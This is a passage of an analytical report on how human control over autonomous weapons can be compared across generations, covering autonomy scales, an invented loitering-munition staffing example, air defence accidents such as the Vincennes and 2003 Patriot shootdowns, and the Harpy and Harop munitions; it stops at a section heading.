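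| Human decision | Whether a person chooses, approves or can veto a target, and what happens if nobody responds | Manuals, footage of the console, interviews | Mode settings used in combat |
| Time to intervene | Seconds in which an operator can assess a target and still stop the attack | Trials, accident inquiries | System logs, performance of the radio link |
| Weapons per operator | Number that one person supervises, and that person's other duties | Unit structure, training documents, interviews | Ratios used in combat |
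| Fail-safe | How to stop the weapon, and what it does if the link fails | Manuals, test reports | Weaknesses to jamming |
| Information and training | What the operator sees and has learned about the weapon's limits | Training syllabuses, interviews | Intelligence behind a recommendation |
| Predictability | How often the weapon errs, and in what conditions | Test reports, accident inquiries | Most error rates |

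The time an operator has to intervene is easy to overstate. Boulanin and colleagues define latency as the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's execution of it, which can last from milliseconds to minutes. Suppose a console gives an operator 20 seconds to veto a strike. If the video arrives 4 seconds late and the command takes 3 seconds to reach the munition, the operator has only 13 seconds to decide.

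A comparison should also record whether a weapon attacks when its operator does nothing. If operators are overloaded, a system that needs approval to attack will miss some targets, while one that attacks unless stopped will carry out strikes that nobody has reviewed.

Outsiders can usually establish what a weapon can do more easily than what its users are allowed to do with it. If a data sheet lists a munition's endurance as two hours, it probably cannot search for longer, but a commander may have limited it to ten minutes in an order that outsiders never see. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) relies entirely on public documents to study American policy, and acknowledges that classified rules of engagement may contain more about what operators do. A careful record marks each entry as documented, inferred or unknown. A defence ministry that compares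 its own weapons should have far fewer unknowns.

Firlej and Taeihagh also distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which is the trust that people can place in its performance. Predictability therefore belongs in the table. A new version might give operators less time to veto but make a third as many errors, and that improvement would not appear in a record that covered only the operator's console.

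### Scales of autonomy and control

Researchers were ranking levels of automation long before the debate on autonomous weapons. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, which Parasuraman and colleagues later refined. Sharkey adapted such research into five levels for weapons. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini changed his wording slightly and attached different rules to the levels.

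| Adapted level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict on his own version | Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A human selects the targets and starts any attack | Ideal | Default |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them | Acceptable if the human really deliberates | Default |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve the attack | Unacceptable | Possible exception for targets already chosen in planning, or for places without civilians |
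| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a human supervisor can override it | Unacceptable | Possible exception for defending occupied sites and vehicles |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation | Unacceptable | Incompatible with meaningful human control |

Sharkey disagrees with Amoroso and Tamburrini about L3 and L4. Sharkey rejects L3 because of automation bias, citing an experiment in which operators of a missile-control interface became less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. Amoroso and Tamburrini think approval can be enough if people chose the target during planning and the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. A weapon's level therefore does not determine whether people have enough control over it.

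At level 4 of Sharkey's original scale, the human has "restricted time to veto". The adapted version leaves out the time restriction and specifies only that a supervisor keeps the power to override the program and abort the attack. The omission matters when comparing generations, because a navy that cut its crews' veto time from a minute to five seconds would stay at L4 of the adapted scale.

Amoroso and Tamburrini meant the levels to be used with rules about what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making, for example, count as reasons to demand more human control. The same munition at L3 could therefore be acceptable on the high seas but unacceptable in a city.

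Annett and Giordano's five levels cover more of the process that leads to an attack. At level 1 a system gathers data and makes recommendations, and at level 2 it ranks options and shapes the choice between them. At level 3 it carries out limited tasks under supervision, and at level 4 it selects and acts independently within a defined mission. At level 5 it adapts its actions across complex environments, within limits people set beforehand. The scale is useful for decision-support systems because it can capture changes before any target reaches the operator's screen.

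Its drawback is that each level includes a predicted effect on people's thinking. At level 3 the prediction is "reduced depth of engagement", and at level 4 it is that people defer to the system because it seems reliable. These predictions may be right, but a researcher who placed a weapon at level 4 and concluded that its operators had come to defer to it would be assuming what the comparison was meant to test.

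Boulanin and colleagues find that no single combination of their three means of control suits every situation, and they do not rank whole weapons. For one of the three, the interaction between human and machine, they describe four types of choice that closely resemble L1 to L4. They add that a weapon whose operator picks from a list or approves a proposal counts as remotely controlled only if the operator really deliberates. If the operator rubber-stamps the machine's calculation, the weapon could be an autonomous one "masquerading" as remotely controlled.

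Their framework is the best basis for a record because it keeps the parameters separate, though there is often no simple answer to whether control has risen or fallen. One of the ladders can still be used to fill in the entry for the human decision.

### What a single ladder leaves out

It makes little sense to rank some weapons on a single ladder of autonomy, because a weapon's functions can be automated to different degrees. Firlej and Taeihagh separate triggering, targeting, navigation and mobility. By their account, precision-guided munitions move and trigger themselves but do not choose their targets, whereas the South Korean SGR-A1 sentry gun has autonomous targeting but not autonomous triggering or movement.

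Autonomy can also increase in one sense and stay the same in another. Boulanin and Verbruggen distinguish three senses: the human's command over the machine, the sophistication of the machine's decision-making, and the kinds of function it performs alone. A new image-recognition program might make a weapon much more sophisticated while its operator still approves every strike. Conversely, a very simple program can fire a weapon without human approval.

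Ladders also omit the number of munitions and the size of the area they search. An operator who must approve each target is at L3 whether there is one munition or fifty, and whether the search covers a field or a province.

Some critics would discard levels of autonomy altogether. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2012 that defining them was a waste of time and money. It argued that humans supervise all systems to some degree, so every autonomous system is really a joint human-machine one. This is a fair warning about the word "autonomous", but it is still important to measure whether the degree of supervision has changed.

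Others combine several measures into a single score. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes one for cyber weapons. Its illustrative weights are 0.25 each for how well a state understands the system and how well it can predict it, 0.30 for the state's ability to override it, and 0.10 each for time to intervene and for auditing decisions afterwards. The paper reports no published basis for weighting these dimensions. If each dimension runs from 0 to 1, a weapon that scores 0 for time to intervene and 1 for everything else gets 0.90 overall, even though an operator with no time to intervene cannot override it.

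Comparing the parameters one by one is safer. If none is looser than before and at least one is tighter, control has probably increased. If some are looser and others tighter, the reviewer has to explain why the tighter ones make up for the looser ones. Boulanin and colleagues think that limits on the weapon and its surroundings might make supervision unnecessary in some narrow cases when the targets are objects. For weapons aimed at people, they expect that someone will always need to supervise or directly control the attack, because a person's legal status can change at any moment, for example if they surrender.

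### An invented example with three versions

Suppose an army buys three versions of a loitering munition whose software proposes targets, and an operator must approve each target. The figures here are invented. Each munition proposes two targets in ten minutes, and a proper review takes 45 seconds per target. The versions differ only in how many munitions one operator handles and how large an area one authorisation covers.

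| Version | Munitions per operator | Targets proposed in 600 seconds | Review time needed | Time available per target | Area per authorisation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 90 seconds | 300 seconds | 1 sq km |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 360 seconds | 75 seconds | 25 sq km |
| 3 | 12 | 24 | 1,080 seconds | 25 seconds | 400 sq km |

All three versions have a human in the loop and are at L3 of the adapted scale. But the operator of version 3 would need 1,080 seconds of review time and has only 600. This allows at most 25 seconds per target, and less if the operator has to answer the radio or wait for an image to load. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, even the United States, which favours a flexible standard, has told the CCW's expert group that an operator who is only "reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgment, if any.

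Version 2 cuts the time per target by three quarters, but the remaining 75 seconds are still enough for a proper review. Version 3 cuts the time by a further two thirds, to 25 seconds, which is too little. A reviewer who looked only at percentage changes from the previous version would worry about version 2 instead of version 3.

An operator of version 3 who refused to hurry could complete 13 reviews in ten minutes, and the other 11 targets would lapse without approval. The operator would still have real control, as long as commanders accepted the lost opportunities. If they complained about every missed target, the operator would have a strong reason to approve faster. If an update then replaced approval with a veto, the 11 unreviewed strikes would go ahead.

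On these figures, one operator can handle at most six munitions, whose 12 proposals take 540 seconds to review. The practical limit is lower because targets do not appear at regular intervals. If three proposals arrived together, the operator would start reviewing the last one 90 seconds late, by which time a vehicle could have driven away or a bus could have pulled up beside it. The result also depends heavily on the 45 seconds allowed for each review. If a proper review took only 20 seconds, version 3 would need 480 seconds and would pass, so the review time should be measured in tests with trained operators.

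Boulanin and colleagues cite a much stricter staffing rule by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, which requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. If each munition counts as a vehicle with one payload, version 1 needs 3 people, version 2 needs 9 and version 3 needs 25. The rule is unlikely to become a standard because an army that followed it would save no staff by using swarms, but it shows that some specialists consider a single operator far too few for safety.

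The area grows even faster than the number of munitions, from 1 square kilometre in version 1 to 400 in version 3. If planners had an hour to check the whole area for civilians, they would have the full hour for each square kilometre in version 1, 144 seconds in version 2 and 9 seconds in version 3. More staff or better surveillance could make up for some of this, but the record would have to show that the army had provided them.

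It also becomes harder to say what the commander has authorised. Roff and Moyes note that the organisation Article 36 calls for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", while others use the term differently. With version 3, one authorisation can lead to 24 strikes, some up to 28 kilometres apart. If these strikes are all one attack, a commander may have considered it carefully, but if each strike is a separate attack, the only person who considered each one had 25 seconds to do so.

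Since nothing else differs between the versions, human control has weakened. Operators are less able to check and stop attacks, planners are less able to foresee them, and no one else has gained control in return. The army could compensate, for instance by restricting version 3 to attacking warships in waters closed to civilian vessels. Control would then be weaker in some respects and stronger in others. Concluding that the accepted standard has also fallen would require evidence, beyond these figures, that the army considers 25 seconds sufficient.

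### Errors that distort a comparison

Researchers often rely on manufacturers' brochures because little else is public. Many entries in the ICRC's 2016 list of existing weapons cite manufacturers' websites, including the entry that describes the American Switchblade as able to operate autonomously or by remote control. Just Security reports that operators of early versions of the Switchblade 600, a later model, largely piloted it themselves. This could mean that human control increased from one model to the next, but it is at least as likely that the two sources use "autonomous" in different senses. A brochure is reasonable evidence of a munition's weight or range, but claims about autonomy need support from a manual, a test or someone who has operated the weapon.

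Another error is to assume that users use all of a weapon's capabilities. Bode and Huelss write that the SGR-A1 can in theory select and engage a person by itself, whereas Firlej and Taeihagh say that its trigger is not autonomous. Both statements could be true if the gun has an autonomous mode that its operators do not use. The ICRC similarly says that sentry guns appear to need a person's authorisation to attack, but that some reports suggest they could attack without it. The record should have separate entries for what a weapon can do, what its users are allowed to do and what they are known to have done. Written rules can also be misleading, because operators who are ordered to review every target may not have time to do so.

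Researchers can also produce a trend through their choice of weapons, because someone who already believes that control is declining can easily think of three munitions that fit. A better approach is to set a selection rule before looking at the human role, such as including every loitering munition that at least three armies have bought. Boulanin and Verbruggen's dataset, which covered 381 military systems in April 2017, shows that broad coverage is possible. But they describe it as non-comprehensive, and it records what existed or was under development at the time, not how each weapon had changed.

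A fair sample also includes weapons that armed forces cancelled or withdrew. The ICRC's list has two American examples: the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a swarm of loitering munitions that never got beyond development, and the CAPTOR mine, which is no longer in service. The reason for each decision matters because a force that drops a weapon to save money has not necessarily rejected its level of human control.

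The sample should also include upgrades that left the human role unchanged. A new generation begins only when that role changes, so a munition upgraded ten times without such a change would still count as one generation. A study limited to weapons with several generations would exclude this munition and lose the best evidence that armed forces can improve a weapon without changing what its operators do.

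## Human control in air defence systems

An air defence system finds and tracks aircraft or missiles and, if necessary, shoots them down to protect a ship, a base or a population. By the Second World War, gunners had mechanical help in aiming at aircraft, and machines have taken over more of their work ever since. Generations of air defence systems can therefore be compared over a longer period than those of most weapons. Three American systems illustrate this shift. Phalanx is a fast-firing gun that forms a warship's last line of defence. Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Patriot is a land-based missile system that the US Army originally designed to shoot down aircraft.

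### From detection to launch

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, explain how air defence systems work. A radar detects an object, and a computer calculates its position, speed and course. Software then classifies the object, perhaps as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar signals. The computer also checks whether the object is in a zone where the system may fire, and compares its course with the flight paths of friendly and civilian aircraft. Some systems send a radio query known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. A missing answer does not prove that the aircraft is hostile, because its transponder may be faulty.

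If several objects look threatening, the computer ranks them by rules people set beforehand. It then selects a launcher and works out where the interceptor can meet the target. In manual mode, an operator authorises the launch, while in automatic mode the system fires at whatever meets its criteria unless an operator stops it.

Engineers cannot describe every hostile missile exactly, so they define a range of speeds, heights and angles that the system classifies as a missile. A system with a narrow range will miss a missile that flies slightly slower than expected, but one with a wide range may mistake a friendly jet for a missile. The people who choose the range therefore make part of the decision to fire, often years before anyone launches an interceptor.

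The two modes can also be more alike than they sound. Bode and Watts argue that when a system works at machine speed, an operator who is supposed to approve each attack can in practice be left with only a time-limited veto. The weapon would officially be at L3 on Amoroso and Tamburrini's adapted scale but work much like one at L4.

### Phalanx and Aegis

In the Second World War, American naval gunners tracked enemy aircraft by hand, while their Mark 14 gunsight corrected for how far the target would move before the shells arrived. Faster aircraft and missiles later left gunners less time to do this. In 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles, which made navies worry that their defences reacted too slowly. The Phalanx gun system entered service around 1980. In automatic mode, it can search for, track, assess and fire at targets without further human action.

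Phalanx can already perform the whole sequence from detecting a target to firing at it, so later changes to what it attacks and where may matter more than any further automation. Armies use a land version to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells, and the guns on warships can also attack small boats, which have people aboard. Users also differ in how much they let the gun do automatically. A British defence minister told Parliament in 2014 that a person had to authorise weapons release even with Phalanx, so British crews officially had more control than the automatic mode requires.

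Aegis took over tracking many aircraft and ships at once and combining information from several sensors. In the 1980s it could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, so the crew had to decide. In 2005 Aegis became able to intercept ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts think this probably required more automation, but they do not document which human decisions the automation replaced, so little is publicly known about how the crew's role changed between versions.

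### A catalogue of 28 systems

Bode and Watts compiled a catalogue of 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated, to find out whether upgrades had gradually reduced human control. It covers 11 short-range systems such as Phalanx, 11 that defend a wider area, such as Patriot, and 6 designed to intercept ballistic missiles. Each entry describes the system's history, range, targets, upgrades and automated functions. Bode and Watts also included response times and the number of targets each system can handle at once, where they could find them, as rough indicators of how much control people have.

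Bode and Watts relied on manufacturers' publicity, defence ministries, think tanks, news reports and existing databases. They acknowledge that many technical details are secret, that their sources use "autonomous" in different senses, and that the rules of engagement, which determine what crews may do, are hard to establish. Manufacturers are also unlikely to publicise failed tests. Bode and Watts did not choose the systems at random, and deliberately included three types that had shot down airliners, as well as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which campaigners had considered unproblematic. The catalogue can therefore show that a problem exists, but not how common it is.

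In automatic mode, several short-range systems, including the Crotale, the Goalkeeper and the Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. The longer-range Russian S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone could deliberate meaningfully in six seconds.

However, that figure measures how fast the machine can act, and an operator may have more time. If a missile will arrive 60 seconds after detection and the system needs 20 seconds to prepare a shot, the crew has at most 40 seconds to decide, ignoring the interceptor's flight time. If an upgrade cuts the preparation to 6 seconds, the crew has up to 54. This extra time exists only if the crew still has to approve the launch. If the system fires as soon as it is ready, the upgrade leaves them less time than before. Response time is a poor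 measure of human control unless the operating mode is also recorded.

Upgrades can also give operators better information. The manufacturer of the Crotale says the system's infrared camera lets operators see whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, whereas radar shows only that something is there. This is a sales claim, but it is plausible. Bode and Watts cite it as an example of how people benefit from staying involved.

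Their main finding is that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision. They argue that this makes the job harder in two ways. Operators may have too little to do for hours and then too much in a few seconds, which makes it difficult to stay alert. Operators also lose practice in judging targets, so when the system makes a mistake they must question reasoning they no longer understand. The catalogue shows that automation is widespread, but most of the evidence about operators comes from research on human performance and from accidents.

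### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser had the Aegis combat system, but Captain William Rogers himself decided to fire because he believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was approaching.

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that the sensor data had been accurate. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history of the incident, the ship's radar showed the airliner climbing, and the airliner's transponder was sending only a civilian code. The ship's crew believed that the airliner was descending towards them and had sent a military code.

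The military code most likely came from an F-14 on the ground. An operator had directed the IFF query at the airport where the airliner took off, and the equipment did not automatically move the query with the aircraft. Cox blames the altitude error on a change of label. Aegis first labelled the airliner track 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another American ship, USS Sides, had given it. Aegis reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending far away. When Rogers asked about track 4474, he got a correct answer about the Navy jet instead of the airliner. Crowe's review calls the altitude error the most puzzling mistake and says the inquiry could not satisfactorily explain it.

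By Crowe's account, Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. He was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off 27 minutes late. A sailor checked the timetable in the dark control room but did not find the flight, partly because of a time-zone difference. The ship sent ten warnings, seven of them on a military frequency and none on the frequencies used by air traffic control.

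Automation contributed to the USS Vincennes disaster, although a person made the decision to fire. Aegis changed the aircraft's track number automatically, and the main display did not clearly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The captain of USS Sides, which did not have Aegis, correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner. He did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its more advanced radar gave it a better picture. His trust in that technology removed a possible human check on the decision.

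Other causes had little to do with automation. After an Iraqi attack on the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the navy had given captains more freedom to fire. Rogers had also pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters against standing orders. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible and thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 identification. His judgment deserves some caution because, according to Cox, he had told the press the ship was in international waters and later admitted this was wrong.

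The Pentagon disciplined nobody but announced changes to Aegis displays and psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Bode and Watts add that the incident led to a seven-year research project and a series of improvements to how Aegis presents information. These changes gave the crew a better chance of judging a target correctly but did not return any automated functions to human control.

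### How Patriot crews came to rely on automatic mode

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard needed only human authorisation to start, and then its computer performed most of the tasks. That made sense in a nuclear war, when commanders would accept high risks. But Patriot operates much lower, in airspace that it may share with friendly and civilian aircraft.

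Early studies that Hawley worked on found that Patriot's software could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the US Army introduced the system in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it anyway, because Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles flew too fast for people to manage every step of an interception.

The official figures seemed to justify that choice. By those figures, Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put the success rate below 9 per cent. Crews also reported that the system had nearly attacked friendly aircraft several times. Hawley says that the army nevertheless became overconfident, gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the risks of automation and urged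 system developers and trainers to be cautious, but he could not persuade them.

| Period | What changed | What the crew could do |
|---|---|---|
| From 1984 | Guidance ruled out automatic mode | Authorise each launch |
| 1991 Gulf War | Crews used automatic mode against ballistic missiles | Stop an attack that would otherwise proceed |
| 1991 to 2003 | The army relied on automatic mode and cut training and experience | Stop an attack, but with less preparation |
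| After the loss of a Tornado in 2003 | Commanders put launchers on standby | Hold fire until a commander made the launchers ready |
| After the loss of an F-18 in 2003 | The Air Force took over authority to engage, even in self-defence | Fire only with specific permission from the Air Force |

Patriot's basic modes stayed the same, but the army changed which mode it permitted, how it prepared crews and who had to give permission. A researcher who studied only the hardware would miss most of these changes.

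### The friendly-fire losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile and received no reply to its identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The crew had about a minute to decide. According to the British inquiry, which Bode and Watts quote, the crew launched the missile after the target had met all the classification criteria. The crew therefore took part in the decision but accepted the system's misclassification.

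One cause the British inquiry listed was that the classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, which made it easier to mistake a jet for one. The battery was also operating on its own, and the inquiry cited the crew's training and the condition of the Tornado's IFF equipment. The officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot operators had learned to trust the software. It was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the IFF problems, which had appeared in many exercises.

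Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April 2003 the system falsely detected a ballistic missile, an error investigators later attributed to radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready. He only wanted to prepare for an attack, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile with its own seeker, found none, and hit an American F-18.

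Automation was a more direct cause in this case. Nobody chose to attack the F-18, and Hawley doubts that the crew knew at the time that it had hit one. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The standby rule had added a human step, but a person could take that step without realising that it would start an attack.

The incidents killed three airmen and made up two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war. Between the two incidents, a Patriot locked its radar onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery. An army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to be made ready. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had acted as the army had trained them to.

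Hawley blames the army for trusting the system naively and preparing its crews badly. *Machine Failing* (2024) looks at earlier causes, using the Vincennes and Patriot cases to argue that flaws in buying systems and developing software contribute to military accidents. The two explanations are complementary, because poor classification criteria made a mistake likely and inadequate training made it harder for a crew to catch.

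### Malaysia Airlines 17 and Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Investigators found that the launcher had come from Russia and had fired from territory held by pro-Russian separatists. A Buk battery normally has separate radar and command vehicles, but this launcher was operating alone.

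Experts quoted in press reports that Bode and Watts cite think the Buk's crew saw a symbol for a high-flying target but had no link to civilian air traffic information. These experts suggest that the crew mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport. Separatists were fighting the Ukrainian government, and more than ten Ukrainian military aircraft had been shot down over the region in the previous four weeks, yet the region's airspace remained open to airliners. It is unclear which mode the Buk was operating in or how long its crew had to decide, so the case does not show that automation caused the attack. The lack of information about civilian flights is a more likely explanation.

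On 8 January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 system fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran and killed all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops a few hours earlier and feared retaliation. According to an Iranian commander, the crew had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles and mistook the airliner for one. He said the operator tried to get permission to fire but could not reach his superiors, and had about ten seconds to decide.

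Like the Buk crew, the operator apparently lacked a full picture of civilian traffic. Bode and Watts say the operating mode is unclear, but the mistake suggests manual control. An airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software should not have confused them. If so, a person made the classification error, although the short-range system's design left him little time to notice it. The commander had an obvious interest in how the public understood the disaster, so his account of those ten seconds needs independent support.

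These cases do not show that short deadlines alone cause mistakes. Rogers had up to 30 times as long as the Tor operator reportedly did, and still misidentified an airliner. More time would have helped the Vincennes crew only if they had used it to check the correct radar data, and the Buk crew only if they could have obtained information about civilian flights.

### The case for automatic air defence

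If a crew had to approve each interception during a large salvo of ballistic missiles, some missiles might get through. Hawley, one of the sharpest critics of how the army used Patriot, therefore supports highly automated air defence in such cases. He also warns against operators who distrust the machine and interfere too much. Human caution can be deadly too. The captain of USS Stark chose not to engage an Iraqi jet that his crew had observed for an hour, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors.

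Most air defence systems target machines, in a limited area and for a defensive purpose. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has said that Iron Dome and Phalanx seem to remain under meaningful human control. It noted that they operate within tight limits, target munitions and let a person override them.

These are good reasons to treat a gun that shoots down missiles at sea differently from a drone that attacks people in a town. But restricting a weapon to missiles protects pilots and passengers only if it can recognise a missile, and Patriot misidentified a jet as one. Limiting the area a weapon covers does not protect them either if airliners cross that area. Some systems are also no longer restricted to attacking machines. Rosoboronexport, Russia's state-owned arms export company, says that an upgraded naval gun, the AK-630M-2,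 can attack enemy personnel on shore.

Changes made after accidents show that armed forces can restore some human control. After the Patriot losses, the army accepted that the system could be wrong, added checks before firing and taught crews to question its classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when crews faced situations they had not practised.

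The strictest new rule also weakened defence against ballistic missiles. An approaching missile often leaves too little time to get the Air Force's permission to fire, so Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. The United States avoided the consequences only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Commanders would probably not have kept the rule during a heavy missile attack.

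### Which claims the record supports

The record supports the claim that control moves from one group of people to another. Patriot's engineers decided what would count as a missile and its commanders chose the operating mode, so crews had less influence over each attack. After the F-18 loss, control moved again, to an Air Force authority that had to approve every launch.

There is also strong evidence that human control over Patriot weakened between 1984 and 2003. Crews went from approving launches to vetoing them, and the army reduced their training when they needed more. Better software could in theory have compensated, but the system had known problems with classification and IFF, and nobody else gained enough control to make up for what the crews lost.

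This conclusion is harder to extend to air defence as a whole. Patriot crews lost control when a mode intended for ballistic missiles also put friendly aircraft at risk. They did not lose control over missile interceptions, because the original Patriot could not carry them out. Bode and Watts's catalogue seldom provides the figures needed to make this distinction for other systems, such as how long operators had before and after an upgrade or how many mistakes they caught.

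Patriot gives the clearest evidence that the accepted standard of human control fell. The army first told crews not to use automatic mode and later trained them to trust it. American law did not prevent this change. Since 1987 it has allowed ballistic missile defences to use lethal fire only "by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority", but nobody has clearly defined such a decision. Hawley says officials considered the requirement for human control met even if there was little more than "a warm body" at the controls. The standard partly recovered when the Air Force took over the authority to fire.

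Bode and Watts argue more broadly that states have tacitly accepted a reduced human role as an international norm. They acknowledge the reforms after accidents, but argue that these did not lead anyone to reconsider whether further automation was appropriate. This is a fair criticism, but their detailed evidence of how much human control a force considered sufficient comes mainly from Patriot. The widespread purchase of similar systems shows that many states want automatic air defence, but not which modes they permit or how much control they expect their crews to have.

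### Drones and the argument from speed

Defences built against aircraft and missiles increasingly have to deal with drones. CSIS's *Patriot* lists loitering munitions among the targets of newer Patriot versions. The Russian-made Pantsir-S1 had trouble with small, slow drones in Libya, according to press reports cited by Bode and Watts. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in 2025 showed that drone attacks can also happen far from the front.

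Drones weaken the argument that crews need automatic mode because targets arrive too fast, but strengthen the argument that they need it because too many can arrive at once. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes 100 seconds to cover 5 kilometres, while a missile travelling at 1,000 metres a second takes 5 seconds. A crew may therefore have time to examine a single drone, but not a hundred that arrive together. A rule that permits automatic fire only when there are more targets than the crew can assess would keep human approval in the easier cases.

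Evidence that the human role changed in 2025 or 2026 would include new rules on when crews may use automatic mode, or records of how many drones each operator had to assess. New targets alone are not enough to show it. Drones fly low and slowly, so software may confuse them with birds or light aircraft. A force that used an automatic mode designed for missiles against drones without retesting it would repeat the mistake the US Army made when it took Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard.

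## Human control in loitering munitions and attack drones

A loitering munition flies to its targets, may search for them for hours and, in many recent versions, can attack people, whereas a Patriot battery stays close to what it protects and fires at objects in the air. Civilians may enter the area after the launch, so the timing of the last human decision matters a great deal. Human control has not always declined as these weapons have developed. In a successor to one of the earliest, the crew made a decision that had been automated in the original.

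### How a loitering munition finds its target

After launch, a loitering munition follows a preset route or satellite coordinates to an area and circles there. Bode and Watts (2023) examined 24 such weapons in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* and found that all seem able to do at least some of this flying by themselves. Navigation is not a critical function, so the crew has not yet handed over the choice of target. Whether the crew hands over that choice depends on how the munition finds a target.

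A radar-homing munition carries a radio receiver. Before launch, the crew enters the frequency bands that enemy radars use. When the receiver detects a matching signal, the munition flies to the signal's source and explodes. The munition therefore selects the individual radar. It is unlikely to mistake a lorry for a radar, but it cannot detect people standing next to the antenna.

With a target lock, a person picks the individual object. The operator watches video from the munition's camera and marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software then steers the munition to keep that vehicle in view. If smoke or trees briefly hide the vehicle, the software may start tracking a similar one nearby.

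A munition that recognises a class of object can attack without an operator marking the target. Its developers train software on images of tanks, for example, and the software searches the video for anything similar enough. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that such a system compares the camera's picture with examples loaded beforehand and steers towards the match, but does not understand the situation as an operator does. Such a munition can find a target that no person has seen, but it can also make mistakes that a person would easily avoid, such as attacking a tank that serves as a war memorial.

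A munition can use the same camera and computer to stay locked on a target or to recognise a class of object, so it may not be possible to tell from the hardware which it did.

### From Harpy to Harop

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air defence radars. According to Bode and Watts, the company lists its endurance as nine hours and its communication range as 200 kilometres. If the enemy switches off the targeted radar, a Harpy can break off its attack and go back to circling. If the launch crew has no data link to the weapon, the enemy can therefore stop an attack more easily than the crew can.

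IAI began work on the Harop in the late 1990s and unveiled it in 2009. It has a daylight and infrared camera. In the mode that IAI advertises, the crew chooses the area, can redirect the munition in flight, and looks at the target on video before deciding to attack. The crew can also call off the attack and try again with the same munition. A Harpy crew without a data link can only choose the area and the type of signal.

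Human control over each attack therefore increased from the Harpy to the Harop, if crews use the Harop as advertised. This is hard to check because the ICRC says the Harop can also attack autonomously, and Bode and Watts could not verify when crews had used either weapon in autonomous or manual mode. The increase may have begun before the Harop entered service, since IAI developed a data link in the early 2000s that let a person designate targets for the Harpy.

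The Harop's camera also widened the choice of targets. The Harpy attacks radars that are transmitting, while IAI offers the Harop for "time-critical, high-value, relocatable targets" and, according to Bode and Watts, for urban warfare. A radar signal is a fairly reliable sign of a particular kind of object, but someone has to decide what in a camera image is a target. This gave the designers a practical reason to involve a person, whatever they thought of the Harpy's level of control. The Harop is evidence that human control increased, but because IAI continued to advertise the Harpy, it is not evidence that the standard for acceptable control rose.

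A new generation of a weapon can increase human control, and anyone who argues that standards are falling has to accept this. They can still argue more narrowly that armed forces involve an operator only when the type of target is not distinctive. If software later becomes good enough to recognise vehicles on video, the practical reason for involving an operator would disappear. The resulting weapon could attack as wide a range of targets as the Harop with as little human involvement as the Harpy.

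### Shorter searches, wider targets

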